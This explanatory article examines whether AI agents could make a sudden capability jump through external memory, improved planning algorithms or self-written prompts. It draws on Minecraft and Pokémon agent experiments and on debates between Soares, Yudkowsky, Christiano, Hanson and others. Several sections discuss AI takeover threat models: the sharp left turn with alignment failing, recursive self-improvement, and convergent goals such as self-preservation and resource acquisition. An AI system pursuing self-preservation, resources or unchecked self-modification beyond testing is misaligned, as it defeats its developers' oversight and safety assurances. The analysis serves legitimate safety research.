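# How an AI system could make itself suddenly more capable: external memory, better planning algorithms and self-written prompts

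## What the three routes change in an AI system, and what counts as a jump

An AI system can become more capable after training without any change to the trained model. It can keep notes in external storage and read them later, use a better procedure for searching through possible plans, or rewrite the instructions it works from. Some researchers expect that one of these changes could raise a system's abilities suddenly, far faster than the earlier trend. Others expect steady gains, or gains that stop once the system makes full use of what it learned in training.

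### One long task

In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) placed four AI agents in a newly generated world of the video game Minecraft and gave them one goal, to kill the Ender Dragon, the monster at the end of the game. An agent here is an AI system that acts in many steps and sees the result of each before it chooses the next. The agents took 27 hours and 14 minutes to kill the dragon. In that time they wrote 2,783 short programs, and their characters died 605 times.

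Each agent ran on Gemini 4 Argon, a large language model from Google. Such a model is a neural network, a web of simple arithmetic units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. Training sets the weights by gradient descent. The training program measures the error in the network's output, works out which way a small change to each weight would reduce it, moves each weight slightly in that direction, and repeats the process an enormous number of times. After training, the weights normally stay fixed. The Minecraft run had no training step, so nothing the agents learned about the dragon in those 27 hours changed the weights.

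A model with fixed weights carries nothing over from one call to the next. It works only from the text it is given in each call, and the context window limits how much text that can be. Before the win, the four players called the model roughly 24,000 times and processed about 1.35 billion tokens of input, or about 56,000 tokens a call (a token is a word or a piece of one). Part of that input was the prompt, which contains the model's instructions. Only one paragraph and a brief note about the team dealt with the game itself; the rest was general advice to check results, build reusable tools and record lessons. The model also wrote about 4 million tokens of "thinking", or chain of thought, which is step-by-step reasoning it writes before acting. It needed tools to act, chiefly a programming library that lets a short program read a player's surroundings and order moves such as walking or digging.

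The scaffold consists of the prompt, the tools, the stored notes and the code that connects them. Many papers call it the "harness" instead, and *SIA* (2026) treats the two words as equivalent.

### Where each route acts

When an agent's history grew too long for the context window, the agent compacted it, and the model lost any detail that the compacted version left out. External memory avoids this loss. The agents had instructions to write down whatever had to survive a compaction, and they kept these notes in files that the whole team could read. Nineteen minutes into the run, one agent warned the others about a quirk in the library's crafting function. A helper function with the fix appears in 655 programs, and each of the four agents wrote some of them.

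A planning algorithm chooses actions by predicting and comparing their consequences. The Minecraft agents had a basic one from the start, a human-written plugin that plans walking routes around obstacles. If someone replaced it with a better route planner, the agents would arrive sooner, even though the same model would be making the same decisions about where to go.

Self-written prompts appeared in the last stage, where the dragon killed the players 69 times. Between attempts, the agents wrote themselves rules never to wait on the arrival platform and to approach the dragon only while it was perched. Memory and prompts are hard to separate here, because such a rule is stored like any other note but works as an instruction once an agent reads it back.

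*Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built to use all three routes. Google's Gemini models played Pokémon games through a bare interface of screen images, a text map and buttons. At regular intervals, the same model also acted as the Refiner, which read the recent play, looked for signs of failure such as walking in circles, and edited the main prompt, a set of specialised helper agents, a library of reusable routines, and the memory. Play continued without a restart.

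The routines included route-finding programs that the model wrote and repaired itself. Karten and colleagues scored them against Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method that always finds the shortest path. At the start of a 24-hour run, the best tenth of the programs produced routes nearly 50% longer than the shortest path. The excess fell below 10% early in the run and stayed there. Planning thus improved with no change to the weights, but the possible improvement was limited because no program can beat the shortest path.

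The benefit of the self-refining scaffold depended heavily on the model. On Pokémon Emerald, the strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached every milestone at a median cost of $130 with the scaffold, compared with 98% of milestones for $215 with the bare interface. The weakest, Flash-Lite, reached 20% of the milestones with the bare interface and 13% or fewer with the scaffold.

Edits persist even when they are bad. In an earlier run of the same project, on a game called Yellow Legacy, the agent deleted one of its tools, wrote a replacement for navigating a menu, and added a note to its memory that it must trust the new tool's output. Its calls to the tool did not match the format the scaffold required, and the agent stayed stuck for 1,003 turns, about three and a half hours.

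### The same thing in symbols

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey of the field, write an agent at round t as a pair:

Aₜ = (θₜ, Σₜ)

Here θ (theta) stands for the weights and Σ (sigma) for the scaffold. The scaffold has four parts: prompts, memory, tools, and control logic, meaning the code that decides what runs when. When an agent improves its scaffold alone, two things hold from one round to the next:

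θₜ₊₁ = θₜ

Σₜ₊₁ = U(Σ₁, …, Σₜ; E)

E is whatever the agent produced while it ran, such as records of its attempts, criticisms of them or proposed edits. U is the rule that turns this material into lasting changes. Training does the reverse: it updates θ and leaves Σ alone. (*Continual Harness* also has a separate part that trains a smaller model during play, which changes θ and so falls outside the three routes.)

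This scheme has no separate symbol for planning. A route finder that the model can call is a tool, while code that makes the model propose ten plans and keeps the best would count as control logic.

Ren and colleagues also define a separate temporary state, X, which holds the working text of the current task, such as a chain of thought, and normally disappears when the task ends. An agent that thinks longer about one problem changes only X, so it starts the next problem unchanged. If it saves what it learned, it also changes Σ.

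An agent can gain new abilities even if its weights stay the same (θₜ₊₁ = θₜ), because what it does depends on both θ and Σ. Σ can hold things that the weights never contained, such as the location of a portal in a world generated that morning, or an exact search that a language model could not carry out on its own. Only experiments can show how much of the gain from a better scaffold comes from such additions and how much comes from abilities the model already had but wasn't using.

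### Measuring a jump

"Sudden" needs a yardstick, and the research group AI Impacts has a usable one. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across the board) defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what the past trend would predict. Its size is the number of years of past progress that arrive at once:

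size = (new value − last value) ÷ past progress per year − years since the last value

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a measure that stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, until a new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Since it took 5 years, the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of at least ten years substantial and one of at least a hundred years large. Because the formula subtracts the time that has passed, a field that stalls for a century and then returns to its old trend line in a day scores zero.

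For trends that grow by a constant percentage, the same logic applies to growth rates. If a measure has been doubling every year and then rises eightfold in one year, it has made three years of progress in one, a jump of only two years. This matters for AI because a very large gain in a fast-moving field can be a small discontinuity.

AI Impacts illustrated the measure with computer chess. On a Swedish list that ranks programs by playing them against each other, the best rating seemed to jump in 2007 by a bit over five years' worth of earlier progress. The group's later case study, *Historic trends in chess AI*, revised this to a four-year jump in 2008, well short of the ten-year threshold. A new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the top spot just as the testers moved some programs to much faster computers. Ratings also jumped at about that time on lists that had kept their old hardware, so the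 better program accounts for part of the rise and the faster computers for the rest.

It is easy to make the same mistake when comparing AI agents. A new scaffold often makes more calls to the model than the old one, and some of its apparent gain may come from the extra computation. The Pokémon figures above are useful partly because they show each run's cost alongside its progress.

The choice of measure can also create an apparent jump. The number of Ender Dragons killed by AI agents with no game-specific tools went from zero to one in a single run. By the formula, that is infinitely many years of progress. AI Impacts sets such cases aside, because the first example of anything gives this result, and looks for a broader measure that people were already tracking. On a broader measure, the Minecraft result is a much smaller advance. Faldor and colleagues report that a community project had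 recently killed the dragon with a single agent that had 37 ready-made Minecraft tools.

### Steps, loops and overhangs

People who predict a jump may have quite different processes in mind, and arguments about the subject often slide from one to another.

The simplest kind of jump is a one-off step, in which someone finds a better method, ability rises once, and progress then continues at its old pace. Deep Rybka 3 was probably an example.

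An improvement loop is a process in which each gain helps to produce the next. AI Impacts points out that a loop is not strictly a discontinuity, because each step is only a little faster than the one before, though a loop that sped up enough would look much like one from outside. A system can also accumulate gains without being in a loop. In Pokémon Red, runs that inherited a refined scaffold and kept refining it reached every milestone with fewer button presses than runs that began from nothing. The inherited notes and routines made the agent a better player. They would form a loop in the full sense only if they also made the agent a better Refiner, which the button-press counts don't measure.

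An overhang is ability that is already present but unused because one piece is missing. Chess again provides an example, in which the missing piece was software. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* reports an experiment with Stockfish 8, a modern chess program rated at about 3,400 on the Elo scale of playing strength. Slowed to the speed of a 1997 home computer, the program still played at around 3,000. The paper estimates that it would have matched Garry Kasparov, the world champion, on a processor already available in 1994, whereas IBM needed a supercomputer to beat him in 1997. By this estimate, chess had a hardware overhang of about ten years.

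Yet the Swedish list shows no ten-year jump between 1984 and 2018. The idle capacity was there the whole time, and programmers used it gradually as they found one improvement after another. So an overhang makes a jump possible, but something still has to put the idle capacity to use all at once.

The Minecraft run included a small release of this sort. The team lit the portal to the dragon's island a little over 13 hours in, but made no progress for most of the next eight hours. Then one agent worked out that ten crystals on top of tall pillars kept healing the dragon, and that a player could reach them by stacking dirt. The team destroyed all ten over the next four hours and forty minutes, and the dragon died 39 minutes after the last one. Gemini 4 Argon had learned a great deal about Minecraft from its training data, and the crystals' function is basic knowledge among players, so the model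 very likely had this information from the start and failed to use it. This was therefore an overhang, and a one-off step released it. There was no loop, because beating the dragon did not make the agents any quicker at working out how to beat other challenges.

Either of these processes can produce a jump on its own. Showing that self-improvement loops die out would not rule out a large overhang, and finding an overhang does not suggest that a loop will start once the overhang is used up.

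### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about how much unused ability today's weights contain. A better memory or a well-written instruction could bring it out quickly if there is a lot. If there is little, the scaffold has to supply the new ability itself, and then it matters whether the notes, search code and prompts that a system developed on one task also help with a new task or a new model. Flash-Lite's results give reason to doubt that they will.

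People also disagree about whether a system that gets better at its tasks gets better at improving itself too, and by enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement. Even people who expect large gains eventually disagree about how quickly they will come. Those who predict a "sharp left turn", in which abilities suddenly spread to many new areas while the system's good behaviour fails to keep up, think a system could gain a critical component within a short time. AI Impacts found that jumps equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate were rare across technologies, and would want a specific reason to expect one here.

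The three routes also matter for safety, because developers train and test a model inside particular scaffolds. If the system later rewrites its own memory, planning code or instructions, it becomes an agent they have not tested, even though its weights are unchanged. How much of the earlier assurance still applies is an open question.

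## The case that these routes lead to a sudden jump

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares predicted that some team would one day build an AI system whose abilities carry over to fields far outside its training. The system would master physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the world more or less on its own. Soares calls this moment the "sharp left turn". The system would probably need no training for its most skilled feats, just as humans reached the moon without natural selection for rocket engineering.

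Soares bases his argument on humans, the only available example of general intelligence. Natural selection acted on animals continuously, but capabilities rose sharply when humans arrived. With machines, humans soon beat every other animal on old measures such as flying speed, altitude and weight of cargo. Soares explains this by a pull towards good thinking. In his view, very different tasks teach the same lessons about forming accurate beliefs and acting on them, because the same simple logic underlies them all. A system that has absorbed enough of this logic can apply it almost anywhere. He sees no similar pull towards the goals that developers intended, so he expects safety training to fail when an AI system's capabilities jump.

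Soares lists the usual replies (natural selection is not an intelligent process, humans were not so far above the evolutionary trend, culture was a one-time invention) but mostly declines to argue the point. He thinks most of the evidence that could give early warning is already available, so people who doubt him now will probably doubt him until it is too late. A technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind, and so might seeing AI pass certain thresholds of ability without a sharp turn, though he can't specify the thresholds in advance. This makes the prediction hard to test. His account also leaves open what inside an actual system would cause the turn.

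### The separate claims

The Alignment Forum's *Sharp Left Turn*, a reference page on a website for AI safety research, lists a post by Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma, Ramana Kumar and Mary Phuong that tries to make the scenario concrete. They split it into claims that could be true or false separately:

- **Claim 1:** an AI system's abilities will generalise far, so that it does well in many fields without any training or tuning for them.
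- **Claim 1a (optional):** its abilities in different fields will all generalise at the same time.
- **Claim 1b (optional):** this will happen in one discrete step rather than continuously.
- **Claim 2:** alignment techniques, meaning methods for making a system pursue what its developers intend, will stop working during the transition even if they worked before.
- **Claim 3:** humans won't be able to prevent or fix this, because they notice too late or can't make progress in the time they have.

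Only claim 1b is strictly about a jump. Claim 1a would make a jump broader. Both are labelled optional, meaning that they raise the danger but aren't essential to it. According to a later comment on the post, a threat model that many safety researchers share includes claims 1 and 3 but not 1a and 1b. So people can reject the idea of a sudden jump and still expect most of the danger.

Krakovna and her colleagues trace claim 1 to the idea that general intelligence has a "core", a single most effective way of updating beliefs and choosing actions. Claim 1a rests on the idea that gains from intelligence in different fields are highly correlated. Neither idea implies how fast a system would acquire the core, so the explanation for a jump has to come from the mechanisms they list.

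### Learning faster than training does

They argue that abilities will generalise far if the system learns and thinks outside the process that trained it. Four of the mechanisms come from the AI researcher Paul Christiano: a model could run a search internally, host something like natural selection inside itself, reason about how to think better, or hand work to helper agents.

Another possibility is a system that learns faster than gradient descent by writing documents to itself or searching over prompts. Gradient descent usually needs many examples to teach a lesson, whereas a note written after a single failure can change what the model does the next time it reads it. The Minecraft agents' rule never to wait on the dragon's arrival platform is a small example. Searching over prompts takes longer, since the system has to try each candidate and compare the results, but it still needs no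 training run. If most of a system's learning moved into notes and prompts, its abilities could improve as it worked, without waiting for developers to train it again.

Krakovna and her colleagues also suggest that training could produce a general method of learning that replaces a collection of specialised tricks. That would change the weights, so it falls outside the three routes. But the model might still apply the method to its own notes after its weights are fixed.

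In one mechanism on the list, developers give a model a permanent memory store, its knowledge grows, and at some critical point its abilities increase sharply. Until then, everything seems under control, including the alignment techniques. Withholding the store might not prevent the jump, because a system whose outputs affect the world can receive traces of them back as inputs. For example, an agent that posts a solution on a public website and finds it there a week later has in effect kept a note. The list doesn't explain why any particular amount of knowledge would be critical, which is a serious gap in an argument for a jump.

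Another possible mechanism is an input that switches the model to a faster way of thinking, such as an explanation of how to reason step by step in a certain field. The same computation might then produce a week's worth of thought instead of a day's. A person could supply this input, or a model that writes its own prompts could find it. Taken literally, the example would be a sudden sevenfold gain. If the amount of thought per unit of computation had been doubling every year, that would equal about 2.8 years of earlier progress, well short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity. To reach that threshold, the new way of thinking would have to be far faster, or make the system good at things it previously could not do at all.

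### One skill that holds back the rest

The group's argument for claim 1b relies on an overhang, in which a system improves steadily at many skills but a single weak skill limits its performance in many fields. Once something fixes the weak skill, all the others become useful at once.

Suppose, for illustration, that a job requires five independent skills and the system must get all five right. It succeeds 95% of the time at four of them and 5% of the time at the fifth:

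0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.04

If a job requires five independent skills, a system that is 95% reliable at four of them and 5% reliable at the fifth finishes about 4% of jobs. Raising the fifth skill to 95% increases that to about 77%. Earlier progress on the other four would have been barely noticeable, because improving them all from 50% to 95% only raises the overall rate from about 0.3% to 4%. An observer who tracked finished jobs would see almost no progress for years, followed by a sudden jump.

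Krakovna and her colleagues suggest a few candidates for the missing piece. A system might gain situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and how its training and deployment work, and start using this knowledge in its plans. It might also find a better way to learn from low-quality data. They draw an analogy with few-shot prompting, in which a few worked examples in the prompt bring out an ability the trained model already had. External memory would also be a missing piece if an agent were good at every step of a long project but kept forgetting what it had done.

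The arithmetic produces a leap only if the fifth skill improves quickly. If it rose from 5% to 95% over ten years, the number of finished jobs would rise slowly too, much as chess programs used up their hardware overhang gradually. Better prompts are perhaps the most likely to arrive suddenly, since someone can find a short instruction in an afternoon and give it to every copy of a model the same day.

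### Human culture as a precedent

These arguments rely on a comparison with people. Humans 100,000 years ago had basically the same brains as humans today, but they made stone tools and we build nuclear weapons. Genetic evolution explains little of this difference. People invented things, passed them on and built on what they inherited, which happened much faster than genetic change. In an AI system with a fixed model, the weights would stay the same, as human genes largely did, while notes, routines and prompts would accumulate like culture.

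Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, asks readers to imagine a group of mathematicians shut in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out with more and better mathematics than they went in with, although nobody gave them new data. Byrnes calls this open-ended autonomous learning and thinks it has three ingredients: generating ideas, selecting the ones that work, and accumulating new ideas that build on those.

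Of the three ingredients, Byrnes worries most about selection. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing, had a built-in chess simulator with an infallible test for checkmate. Software that checks formal proofs does the same job in mathematics. Law, military strategy and running a business have no such checker, so people rely on what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with everything else they know. Discernment improves with practice, even when nobody supplies the right answers. Byrnes expects a future advance to give AI all three ingredients in any field, which he considers the sharp left turn. He distinguishes this advance from larger training runs, and also from AI doing AI research, since early humans did nothing comparable to redesigning their own brains.

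When Byrnes wrote, he judged that public models lacked the full combination to any significant degree. He did not deny that they could often tell a good idea from a bad one. The trouble was that their judgments didn't last. A person who realises that a belief is wrong can drop it for good, whereas a model could accumulate corrections only within its context window or wait for more training. External memory addresses exactly this weakness. An agent that tests its notes, deletes the bad ones and builds on the rest has a crude version of all three ingredients. (The Pokémon agent that kept trusting its own faulty tool could generate and accumulate. Its selection was what failed.)

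The comparison is looser than it first looks, though, because Byrnes likens the training of the weights to the learning a person does within a lifetime, not to evolution. He likens the human genome to the programmers' code. So the people who built human culture had brains that kept learning, while a model with a notebook but fixed weights does not learn in that way. Byrnes also considers a context window a far more limited place to accumulate knowledge than the weights.

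He expects a slower transition than Soares does. He thinks it could happen in a single training run with a better method, but that a more gradual one is more likely, taking maybe a couple of years, and he expects people to waste that time. He rejects the idea that culture gave humans a single boost which then ran out. He is confident that an observer who looked again after another 100,000 years would be even more shocked than one who looked today.

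### Why a planner would improve its planning

In *P₂B*, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ramana Kumar argue that almost any system that plans will have a reason to improve itself. Without such a reason, a system might not improve itself even if it could. The name P₂B is a recursive abbreviation of "Plan to P₂B Better".

Planning here means using a model of the world to predict the consequences of possible actions, and then taking the actions whose predicted consequences are good. If a planner can't reach its goal with an obvious action now, it can pass the job to a successor that is closer to the goal, usually its own future self. Nearly anything that makes this successor a better planner will help, whatever the goal is. For example, someone who looks up from a phone to find a door handle makes their future self a slightly better planner, because a moment later they will know where to reach.

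Kokotajlo and Kumar sort such steps into three kinds. A planner can make itself or its allies better at planning, with new data or more effective algorithms. It can give itself or its allies better options, for instance through money or a better position. Or it can increase the number of planners that share its goal, for instance by staying in existence or recruiting helpers. They fit self-preservation, self-improvement and resource acquisition, which are standard "convergent instrumental goals" (aims useful for almost any final goal), under these headings. The scaffold's three routes are all of the first kind. Notes give the future planner more data, a new search procedure gives it a better algorithm, and a revised prompt can improve how it uses both.

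An obvious objection to *P₂B* is that it defines "planner" and "better" so broadly that its thesis is true by definition. *P₂B* largely accepts this, and offers the thesis as a useful frame for questions about agency, not as a claim that is important or interesting on its own. One reader added that if gathering resources counts as a way to plan better, then planning better could equally count as a way to gather resources. That seems right, so it is safer to read *P₂B* as an account of which steps go together than of which step is fundamental.

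Another worry is that a planner might keep improving its planning forever and never do anything else. Kokotajlo and Kumar reply that the planner should take any obvious action that leads directly to its goal, and that realistic planners can watch for such actions while they improve.

The argument does not imply any particular speed. A planner has a reason to improve its planning whether the next improvement would add 50% or half a percent, as long as the gain is worth the resources it takes. *P₂B* therefore gives reason to expect that capable agents will use whichever of the three routes are open to them, but whether the result is a jump depends on the size of the gains. In the introduction to Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reports that Kokotajlo himself puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at more than 50%, while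 the researcher Ege Erdil puts it at about 20%. These estimates cover an explosion by any route, including the training of new models.

### Returns on reinvestment

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a colleague of Soares's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued since 2008 that the gains could be enormous. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* quotes his prediction from that year of a "fast, local increase in capability". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the essays from his original debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who disagreed.

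Yudkowsky starts from recursive self-improvement, in which an AI uses its intelligence to redesign the processes that produce that intelligence. He argued that human science never had this loop, because scientists improved their knowledge and tools while the basic algorithms of their brains stayed the same. He thought such a loop would be very unlikely to produce steady, moderate growth. The Alignment Forum's *Recursive self-improvement* quotes him as saying "it should either flatline or blow up".

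Some simple arithmetic shows why one might think so. Suppose each unit of improvement leads, on average, to k further units. One initial unit then leads to a total of:

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − k), as long as k is less than 1

The total is 2 if k is 0.5, 10 if k is 0.9 and 100 if k is 0.99. Once k reaches 1, the total has no limit. Steady growth needs k to stay very close to 1 for a long time, and Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect that of an AI rewriting itself.

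Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, introduces k with an illustration, the first nuclear reactor, though he does not claim that minds behave like uranium. The reactor was a pile of uranium and graphite bricks at the University of Chicago in 1942, and k was the average number of neutrons that each neutron led to. The physicist Enrico Fermi had a neutron-absorbing rod pulled out in stages. The neutron level rose and then settled after every pull except the last, which brought k to 1.0006. The level then doubled every two minutes until the team stopped the reaction 28 minutes later. A small share of the neutrons arrived late, which slowed the doubling. With the same k and no late neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

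So the speed of a loop depends on how long each round takes as well as on k. The three routes fit Yudkowsky's argument because their rounds can be short, though he wrote before language model agents existed. An agent can rewrite its prompt or search code in minutes, while building a chip factory takes years. Yudkowsky's explosion scenario also begins with quick improvements, such as an AI rewriting its software or getting access to many more computers, and reaches new hardware later. The same arithmetic could also fill the gap in the memory mechanism. The critical point could be where one useful note leads, on average, to more than one further useful note.

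Yudkowsky also describes two slower outcomes. In the "intelligence fizzle", results grow only with the logarithm of the effort, so reinvesting them achieves almost nothing. An effort of 1,000 units yields about 6.908, and adding that yield to the effort raises the next result only to about 6.915. In "intelligence combustion", which falls between the fizzle and a sudden jump, AI grows like the world economy, with k slightly above 1, and people have some chance to react.

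Yudkowsky has two main reasons for expecting a sudden jump. First, evolution did not need exponentially more time to produce each gain in the intelligence of human ancestors. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Second, people got all their compound growth from farming, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, which an AI could do. Readers of his 2008 essays objected that real processes usually contain things that slow them down. Yudkowsky replied that economic growth is slowed by things like bureaucracy and conflicting incentives, which an AI would lack.

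Part of this case doesn't apply when the model is fixed. The agent can rewrite its memory, search code and prompts, but not the network that does the rewriting. Yudkowsky's second reason concerns an AI that can change its "brain", and most of this agent's brain is its weights. His argument therefore supports a jump from the three routes only if changes to the scaffold alone can push k above 1.

Yudkowsky never treated self-improvement as the only possible cause of a sudden rise in capability, since human intelligence broke with the past without it. Soares agrees, and writes in a footnote to his essay that self-improvement is one way to take a sharp left turn, and that humans outstripped other animals without understanding or controlling their own minds.

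### Learning on the job

Patel (2025) reached a similar conclusion from practical experience. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, he reported spending over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his podcast. He found them fairly good at small writing tasks but unable to improve at them the way his human editors did. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next one written instructions, and argued that no student would learn to play this way, however good the instructions became.

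Patel concluded that "continual learning", or learning from experience on the job, was a huge bottleneck, and that solving it would bring a huge, sudden jump in the models' value. Copies of a model could work throughout the economy and pool what they learned, so a single AI would in effect learn every job at once, while a person learns one at a time. Patel thought such a system might quickly become a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human abilities, even without further progress in algorithms.

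His argument is a bottleneck argument like Krakovna's, and external memory has a large role in it because a shared store is one way to pool lessons. But Patel doubted that text could capture these lessons well enough. In his experience, adjusting a prompt produced nothing close to human learning, and he expected written summaries of experience to be brittle outside software engineering. Even in software engineering, he had seen the coding agent Claude Code undo an improvement they had worked hard on together, because the reason for it was missing from the summary. He also expected companies to release a broken early version of continual learning first, which would give people plenty of warning.

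By December, Patel had become more doubtful of a sudden jump. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) forecast that continual learning would arrive in stages and might take another five to ten years to reach the human level. He expected rival companies to copy any breakthrough soon, and deploying more copies of an AI to bring diminishing returns. The first thousand copies would each learn a great deal, but later copies would learn less, and he doubted that the millionth would see anything important that the others had missed. He thought that if a complete solution appeared out of nowhere, whoever had it would win outright, but he didn't expect that to happen.

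In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote in November that AI was at most a couple of years, and possibly only months, from matching the best human AI researchers. He now expects automated research to compress so much progress into one year that AI will equal the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still maintained that missing learning abilities make models less productive at ordinary work.

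His new forecast depends on automated researchers that can design and train new models, which changes the weights, rather than on a better notebook or prompt. This brings him closer to Yudkowsky's loop but doesn't change his earlier doubts about text.

### How each route could produce a jump

The arguments give each route its own reason for a jump, and each reason has a condition attached.

| Route | Why it could produce a jump | What would have to be true |
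|---|---|---|
| External memory | Lessons outlast the task and no longer wait for training. Copies can pool them, as Patel suggests, and past a critical point each useful note could lead to more than one further useful note. | Written notes can carry most of what a worker learns from experience, and the agent can tell good notes from bad ones. |
| Better planning algorithm | One general improvement helps in every field where poor planning was the weak skill. By the argument of *P₂B*, the improved planner will also look for further improvements. | The system already has the other skills it needs, and each improvement makes the next one easier to find by enough to keep the process going. |
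| Self-written prompts | A single instruction can unlock a faster way of thinking or an unused ability, and it takes effect in every copy that reads it. | The weights already contain a large ability that ordinary prompts fail to bring out. |

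## The case that the gains are gradual or limited

People who doubt that there will be a sudden jump hold two different views. Gradualists accept that better memory, planning and prompts could eventually make AI far more capable, but they expect the gains to come in many steps. Others think these methods can only draw out what training put into the model's weights, so gains will reach a ceiling unless there is new training, better hardware and testing in the real world. Neither view implies the other. Even if there is a ceiling, one good prompt might lift a system to it in an afternoon, and gradual gains might never reach a ceiling.

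### A poor version comes first

Paul Christiano made the best-known gradualist argument in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably have a slightly worse one that is already extremely useful. Developers will have a strong incentive to build and sell it, so the world will have changed a great deal before the better one arrives. He put this in economic terms, predicting that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with a little under 5% at the fifteen-year doubling time Hanson reported in 2014.

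The essay is about AI in general, but its reasoning also applies to external memory. An agent's first notes may be badly organised and half of them useless, but the agent will still finish some jobs that it would fail without notes. Its developers therefore release it, see where it goes wrong and release a better one. By the time the memory works well, users have already had much of the benefit.

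The same incentive changes the example of the job that needs five skills. With four skills at 95%, the share of finished jobs is about 0.81 times the success rate of the fifth. As the fifth skill rises from 5% to 20%, 50%, 80% and 95%, the share of finished jobs rises from 4% to 16%, 41%, 65% and 77%. At the start, an extra percentage point in the weak skill increases that share 19 times as much as an extra point in any other. Developers who notice this will work on the weak skill first, and the gain will come gradually if that skill can improve by degrees.

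Christiano also answers the comparison between humans and chimpanzees by arguing that whatever a process optimises tends to change smoothly, while its side effects can change very fast. Evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to build technology, so that ability could rise quickly in humans. AI developers aim directly at usefulness, so he expects it to rise more steadily.

In a 2021 response to the essay, Yudkowsky thought a slightly worse version of a technology could come first without progress being gradual. A slightly worse reactor did exist before the Chicago one worked, but only an hour before. If each unit of gain leads to k more units, he noted, raising k from 0.999 to 1.001 changes the total gain from 1,000 units to unlimited. He added that a year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with 95% of its ideas had handled a tenth as many transactions.

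In a 2022 exchange, Christiano said he expected k to pass 1 well before any takeoff, and he did not see k = 1 as the key threshold. He expected progress at that point to be slow by human standards but to speed up over years. He also expected new ways of using very large models to cut the computation needed for an impressive result by a factor of two or maybe ten, rather than a hundred. If that computation had been halving every year, a tenfold cut would equal about 3.3 years of progress.

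A better planning algorithm is perhaps the hardest case to reconcile with the view that gains are gradual. A planner that considers ten options at each of 20 steps has 10²⁰ plans to check. A method whose work grew only with the square of the number of steps would need about 400 operations, and partial progress toward finding it might bring no benefit. A reader of *Takeoff speeds* raised this kind of case. Christiano replied that he knew of no example with significant economic impact, and that even one would make him more sympathetic to a fast takeoff.

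Gradual progress could still be fast. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. In Tom Davidson's model, which that essay discusses, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* expects a gradual transition to leave time to test systems slightly below human level, but also to be muddled, with nobody able to control it. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano expected the process to take only a few years and warned that people could easily mishandle it unless they prepared in advance.

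### Many small innovations

Hanson also expects rapid change once AI can replace most workers. He disagrees with Yudkowsky about whether one small project could pull far ahead of everyone else. In the *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011*, he granted that this could happen and that someone should work on the danger, but he thought the chance was small.

Robin Hanson's evidence was what early movers had gained from the largest disruptions in history. The first humans displaced their rivals almost completely, because the two groups could share little. About half of farming's spread came from farmers taking land and half from locals copying them. Industry gave Edinburgh and northern Europe an advantage, but they still needed a large economy around them. Yudkowsky replied that AI projects didn't behave like parts of an economy, since each tended to write its own code and borrow little from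 the others.

That description fits today's agents less well. The Minecraft team ran on Google's model and used a route planner that somebody else had written. A rival who sees a good prompt can copy it the same day, but the weights of the strongest models are harder to copy. The essay *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that self-improvement is real but rejects a fast takeoff, and it describes two or maybe three laboratories consolidating into an oligopoly. A new scaffold could therefore spread widely while most of the benefit went to whoever had the best model.

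Hanson's deeper claim is that innovation is rarely "lumpy", meaning that its value seldom arrives in a few large packages. Yudkowsky offered a counterexample in AlphaGo Zero, a program that played the board game Go better without any human knowledge of the game. Hanson replied in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* that one big earthquake should barely change anyone's estimate of how earthquakes are distributed, though two in a row should change it more. He proposed using citations to test whether a field is unusually lumpy. Once each citation count is divided by the field's average, citations follow almost the same distribution in most research fields, so an unusually lumpy field should stand out. He later noted that this test would fail if citations reflect a paper's rank within its field and not the size of its advance, because every field would then look alike.

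Small innovations can also add up to a sudden result. One of Hanson's readers gave the example of the first nuclear bomb, where many improvements that would each have left the explosive yield at zero together raised it to 22 kilotons. Similarly, a modest change to an agent's memory could have a large effect if it were the last missing part.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes fifteen of Hanson's reasons against a local explosion. One that bears directly on scaffolds is that, in 60 years of AI research, a system's high-level design had made only a modest difference to its performance. Another is that brains resemble cities, where having many capable details matters more than the overall plan. The list is very compressed. A commenter objected that the works Hanson cites give a much weaker picture, and Muehlhauser agreed.

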